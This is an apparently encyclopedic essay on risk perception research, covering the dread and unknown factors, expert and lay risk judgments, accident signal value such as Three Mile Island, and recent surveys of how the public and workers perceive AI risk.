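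*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) introduced the Basel Risk Norms, the largest recent dataset comparing hazards. It contains average ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, from vaccination to artificial intelligence, on overall risk and the nine traditional characteristics.

Two components accounted for almost 80% of the variance in the nine characteristics, much as in earlier studies, but the first accounted for nearly all of that. It combined dread and fatality with much of what usually belongs to the unknown factor, and it correlated with perceived risk at 0.82. The second component explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. Hussain and colleagues concluded that the division into dread and unknown risk may be too simple for a large and varied set of hazards. The length of the list may matter, because a list that runs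 from very safe to very deadly things could make a general sense of danger stand out more than it did among the 30 items of 1978.

They then tested whether language could predict the average risk ratings without a questionnaire about each hazard's characteristics. They used embeddings, which represent each word as a long list of numbers so that words with related meanings have similar lists. Some embeddings came from large collections of text, and another came from free associations, the words people write down when asked what a cue word brings to mind. The researchers fitted each model to some of the hazards and tested it on others.

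| Information used | Variation in average risk ratings predicted |
|---|---|
| Nine rating scales | 81.8% |
| Free associations | 74.9% |
| Best single text model | 71.9% |
| Text and free associations | 79.4% |
| Nine scales and free associations | 91.0% |

Text and free associations together did about as well as the nine scales. Adding free associations to the scales produced a gain of 9.2 percentage points, which is more relevant to the debate about dread because it means that the traditional questions miss something that affects perceived risk. This supports Sjöberg's general complaint about missing factors, but not his specific proposal, tampering with nature. Hussain and colleagues linked the missing information to the emotional associations of words and to how common or familiar the words are. Their ratings were also averages, so the high percentages are weak evidence of how well either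 method would predict one person's judgments.

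## What dread predicts about experts, accidents and new technologies

Averaged ratings describe groups better than individuals, and their best-known use was to compare groups. For *Rating the Risks*, 15 risk professionals rated the same 30 activities and technologies as the League members, the students and the Active Club. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while the experts ranked it twentieth.

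*Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) gives the correlation between each group's risk ratings and annual deaths.

| Group | Rank of nuclear power among 30 risks | Correlation of risk ratings with yearly deaths |
|---|---|---|
| League of Women Voters | 1 | 0.62 |
| Students | 1 | 0.50 |
| Active Club | 8 | 0.56 |
| Experts | 20 | 0.92 |

The squared correlations show that yearly deaths account for about 85% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only 25% to 38% in the lay groups' ratings. The researchers had death figures for 25 of the 30 items. Some, such as those for handguns, were counts of known victims, while those for nuclear power were uncertain technical estimates. In matching those estimates, the experts were partly agreeing with other experts.

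League members and students ranked nuclear power first for risk, even though they expected fewer deaths from it in an average year than from anything else on the list. Their risk ratings could be predicted almost perfectly from dread, the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal, and their estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. The experts' ratings were unrelated to any of the nine risk characteristics.

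Yet all four groups rated the characteristics in much the same way. The experts agreed that nuclear power was involuntary, potentially catastrophic and dreaded, but these qualities had no visible effect on how risky they rated it.

### The dispute over rationality

Some advocates of nuclear power took the gap as proof that the public's fear was irrational. Slovic replied in his 1987 article that there is "wisdom as well as error" in public attitudes, because lay judgments include legitimate concerns that death counts omit, such as whether the victims chose the risk and whether the people in danger got any of the benefit.

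In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues (1988) made a related point about the technical definition of risk, which multiplies the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. Suppose one technology kills one person every year and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people. Both have an expected toll of one death per year, so they are equally risky by this definition. A person can prefer the first technology without miscalculating, because they care about avoiding a disaster, and statistics can't show that they shouldn't.

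This defense covers only values, though. Someone who expects a nuclear disaster to kill 100,000 people next year is making a factual prediction, which can be wrong. People also make errors when asked directly about deaths. *Facts vs. Fears* describes studies in which students and League members judged how often 41 causes of death occur. They thought homicide killed about as many people as strokes, although strokes killed about 11 times as many. Their estimates correlated at about 0.70 with the number of deaths reported in two newspapers, which gave far more space to homicides and accidents than to disease. News coverage may have distorted the estimates, or newspapers may have covered what readers already found important.

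In his 2016 retrospective, Slovic admitted that his group's early papers had been too harsh on the public. *Facts vs. Fears*, for example, begins by warning that if people's perceptions are faulty, efforts to protect them "are likely to be misdirected", and then spends many pages on laypeople's errors. But it also discusses overconfident experts and says that assessing risk requires both experts and laypeople.

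In his early surveys, Slovic treated dread as one of several qualities of a hazard. He later argued that people judge both how risky and how beneficial something is from their overall good or bad feeling about it. He and his colleagues called this the affect heuristic. If they are right, people who dislike a technology should judge it both more dangerous and less useful than people who like it do.

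Melissa Finucane, Slovic and others tested this in experiments they published in 2000. When participants had less time to think, their ratings of risk and benefit became more negatively correlated. Being told only about a technology's benefits could also change how risky people thought it was. These results are evidence that feelings can affect risk ratings. But the experiments changed how favorably people saw a technology, not how much they dreaded it, so the results don't fully rule out Sjöberg's suggestion that people first decide something is dangerous and then dread it.

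### How much better experts judge risk

The contrast between experts and laypeople became widely accepted on fairly thin evidence. *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed nine studies and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public or more accurately. Most of the studies did report differences, usually with experts seeing less risk, but Rowe and Wright objected that social and demographic differences between the groups could explain them.

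*Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) cites a study of the millennium bug in which 93% of the computer experts were men and 88% were highly educated, compared with 63% and 41% of the laypeople. The experts were also ten years younger on average. Since gender, age and education are all related to risk ratings, a study like this can't show how much of the gap between the two groups' ratings comes from knowing about computers. The Active Club results raise a similar doubt about the original comparison. Its members were business and professional people with no special training in risk, yet they ranked the risk of nuclear power much lower than the League members and students did.

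Wright and colleagues argued that the accepted view of experts' accuracy depended on a single study with 15 experts, who could not plausibly have been experts on everything from mountain climbing to spray cans. The instructions also asked for ratings of "risk" without making clear that the researchers would measure accuracy against death rates. If laypeople thought "risk" included control or dread, the low correlation between their ratings and deaths doesn't prove that they didn't know the death rates.

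These experts also rated 26 of the 30 items as riskier than each lay group did, which Wright and colleagues considered inconsistent with other research. But each person rated the items relative to the one they considered least risky, so the experts' higher numbers could simply mean that they saw larger differences between the safest and most dangerous activities.

Better tests ask directly about the frequency of harm, or compare groups with similar backgrounds:

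- **Physicians:** *Effects of expertise and experience on risk judgments* (1983) compared 23 physicians with 93 students. The physicians judged the risks of several diseases much more accurately but still overestimated them, and they gave higher estimates for diseases that medical journals covered more.
- **Life insurance underwriters:** Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, found that underwriters beat students on several measures, but only by a little. Both groups ordered causes of death fairly well, overestimated the chance of dying from them, and underestimated how much more common some were than others.
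- **Helicopter pilots:** Thomson and colleagues compared 36 experienced Turkish army pilots with 28 trainees. All were men who had attended the same military schools. The pilots' ratings of 13 kinds of incident followed the true frequencies more closely. Trainees gave significantly higher ratings to five incidents, including bird strikes (46 against 30 out of 100) and electrical failures (50 against 30).

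So expertise can improve risk judgments, but how much depends on the job. Wright and colleagues think experts need a task close to their normal work and a way to learn whether their judgments were right. The pilots received a detailed report after every accident, whereas an underwriter may wait 20 years to learn that insuring someone was a mistake.

Major nuclear accidents provide almost no feedback of this kind, so the experts' judgments are hardest to check where they differed most from the public's. *Facts vs. Fears* gives an example from another field. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges contained it.

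### Accidents as warnings

An accident can also change how dangerous people think a technology is. The accident's signal value is the degree to which people see it as a warning that similar or worse accidents may follow.

Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff developed this idea in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), which criticized a common way of calculating the social cost of accidents. Analysts had proposed that the cost of an accident that kills N people depends on N raised to some power α:

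social cost ∝ N^α

Many thought that α should be greater than 1, so that one large accident counts for more than many small ones with the same total deaths. If α is 2, one crash that kills 100 people has an impact of 100² = 10,000, while 100 crashes that kill one person each have a total impact of 100. Slovic and his coauthors argued that no formula based only on the number of deaths is adequate, partly because such formulas ignore what an accident signals about the future.

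In one study, people judged how far an accident involving each of 30 hazards would serve as a warning to society. Slovic's 1987 article showed these judgments on the map of dread and unknown risk. This signal value tended to be greatest for hazards that were high on both factors, such as nuclear power. A train wreck may kill many people without causing much wider disturbance, because railroads are familiar. A small accident at a reactor or a DNA laboratory could have much larger effects if people see it as the first of many.

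A strong reaction to a single accident can be sensible. If a familiar technology has had 1,000 accidents and a new one has had one, another accident raises the familiar technology's estimated accident rate by about 0.1% but doubles the new one's. People learn more from each accident when they know little about the technology. The dread factor matters for a different reason, which is that even a small increase in the probability of a catastrophic accident is important.

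The standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Kasperson and colleagues wrote that the radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone. With N = 0, the formula gives a social cost of zero for any positive α. But the accident devastated the plant's owner and led to stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and greater opposition to nuclear power. Kasperson and colleagues thought it might also have increased concern about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering.

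Three Mile Island was very costly despite causing no immediate deaths, which is enough to refute the formula. But this doesn't establish that signal value caused the costs or predicts their size. The owner would have lost an expensive reactor whatever the public thought, and regulators had good reason to respond to the failures the accident exposed. The ratings for the 30 hazards are opinions about hypothetical accidents, so they don't measure what real ones cost. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to collect signal ratings before many accidents, then compare the later costs of accidents with similar deaths and damage.

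Kasperson and colleagues proposed a broader theory, the social amplification of risk, in which scientists, news media, activists, public agencies and personal contacts can each strengthen or weaken the public's response to a risk. As examples of weakened responses, they gave indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt, which are serious hazards that drew relatively little public interest. The theory helps explain why two accidents with similar signal value might have different consequences. But it includes so many influences that it can explain almost any outcome afterwards, and Kasperson and colleagues acknowledged that its power to predict public responses was still untested.

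### The forecast about DNA technology

In 1987, Slovic thought that DNA technology shared several of the qualities that made nuclear power so difficult to manage, and that it could face some of the same opposition after an accident.

*Facts vs. Fears* described an earlier alarm that arose without an accident. In the 1970s, scientists publicly raised the possibility that newly created organisms could escape and cause contamination. People first praised them for their sense of responsibility, but the debate became heated, and frightening scenarios got the most publicity. The leaders of the field soon regretted raising the subject. Slovic and colleagues thought that merely discussing an unlikely danger could make it seem more likely, because discussion makes it easier to imagine.

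Strong opposition came later, mostly to genetically modified food, and it did not follow a deadly accident. The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops for cultivation between 1998 and 2004. But insulin made by genetically modified bacteria has been on sale since 1982 and has met little resistance. Patients can see an obvious benefit in insulin, while shoppers gained little from crops that mainly helped farmers. Slovic was right that DNA technology could provoke serious opposition, but these events don't test his claim about what would happen after an accident. They also suggest that "DNA technology" was too broad a category to forecast.

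### Surveys of AI

Many surveys ask how risky people think AI is, but this isn't the same as measuring dread. In *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), Philipp Brauner and colleagues compared about 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts. Participants read 71 statements about what AI might do or cause, in areas from health care to war, and rated each for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The experts considered the developments more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did. In their overall judgments, the public gave risk about half as much weight as benefit, and the experts gave it about a third as much.

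This resembles the old gap over nuclear power, but the survey measured general risk and had no dread scale, so it can't show whether dread explains the difference. Rowe and Wright's objection applies here too, since AI researchers differ from the public in more than their knowledge of AI, and many have a professional interest in its success.

*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) used an April 2025 survey of 300 Italian workers, 156 of them in information technology, to measure both the dread and unknown dimensions. Participants rated seven digital hazards from 1 to 7 for overall risk and on nine other scales. The researchers averaged five of those nine scales into a dread score and the other four into an unknown score.

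| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of passwords and other credentials | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Carbone and colleagues placed generative AI in the high-dread, high-unknown part of their map, the same corner as nuclear reactor accidents on Slovic's. The similarity is limited, because AI's dread score was only slightly above the middle of the scale and ranked fourth of the seven hazards. AI stood out for being unknown, scoring almost a full point above any other hazard on that measure. Workers dreaded phishing a little less than generative AI but considered it much riskier.

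Across the seven hazards, the average dread and risk scores in the table correlate at about 0.75. Without internet browsing, which is low on both, the correlation falls to about 0.38. Seven hazards are too few to establish a general pattern either way. The study's own correlations are across people rating the same hazard. For generative AI, people who gave it a higher dread score also tended to rate it as riskier (a correlation of 0.47, or about 22% of the variance explained), while the unknown score was almost unrelated to risk (−0.05).

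The dread score also differs from the traditional factor. It includes control, fatality, voluntariness and whether a risk is common or terrifying, but it replaces catastrophic potential with the number of people exposed. In the larger American survey, exposure belonged mostly to a third factor. A hazard can expose millions of people without being able to kill many of them at once, so the Italian score may miss much of what made nuclear power dreaded.

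The questionnaire defined generative AI as software that creates text, images and video, with ChatGPT and Gemini among the examples. Workers who had these tools in mind may have given quite different answers from those they would give about autonomous weapons or an AI system that escapes human control. All participants used digital tools at work, so they don't represent the general public either. (An IT company funded the study and employed one of its authors, though the paper states that the company had no role in the design or analysis.)

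A high dread score for AI would describe how people see the technology without showing that the danger is real. Nor does the workers' fairly low risk rating show that AI is safe. The scores could still help forecast public reactions. If signal value works as Slovic proposed, people should see an accident as a stronger warning when it involves a technology they find both dreadful and unfamiliar. Carbone and colleagues didn't ask about accidents, so their survey doesn't show whether this holds for AI.
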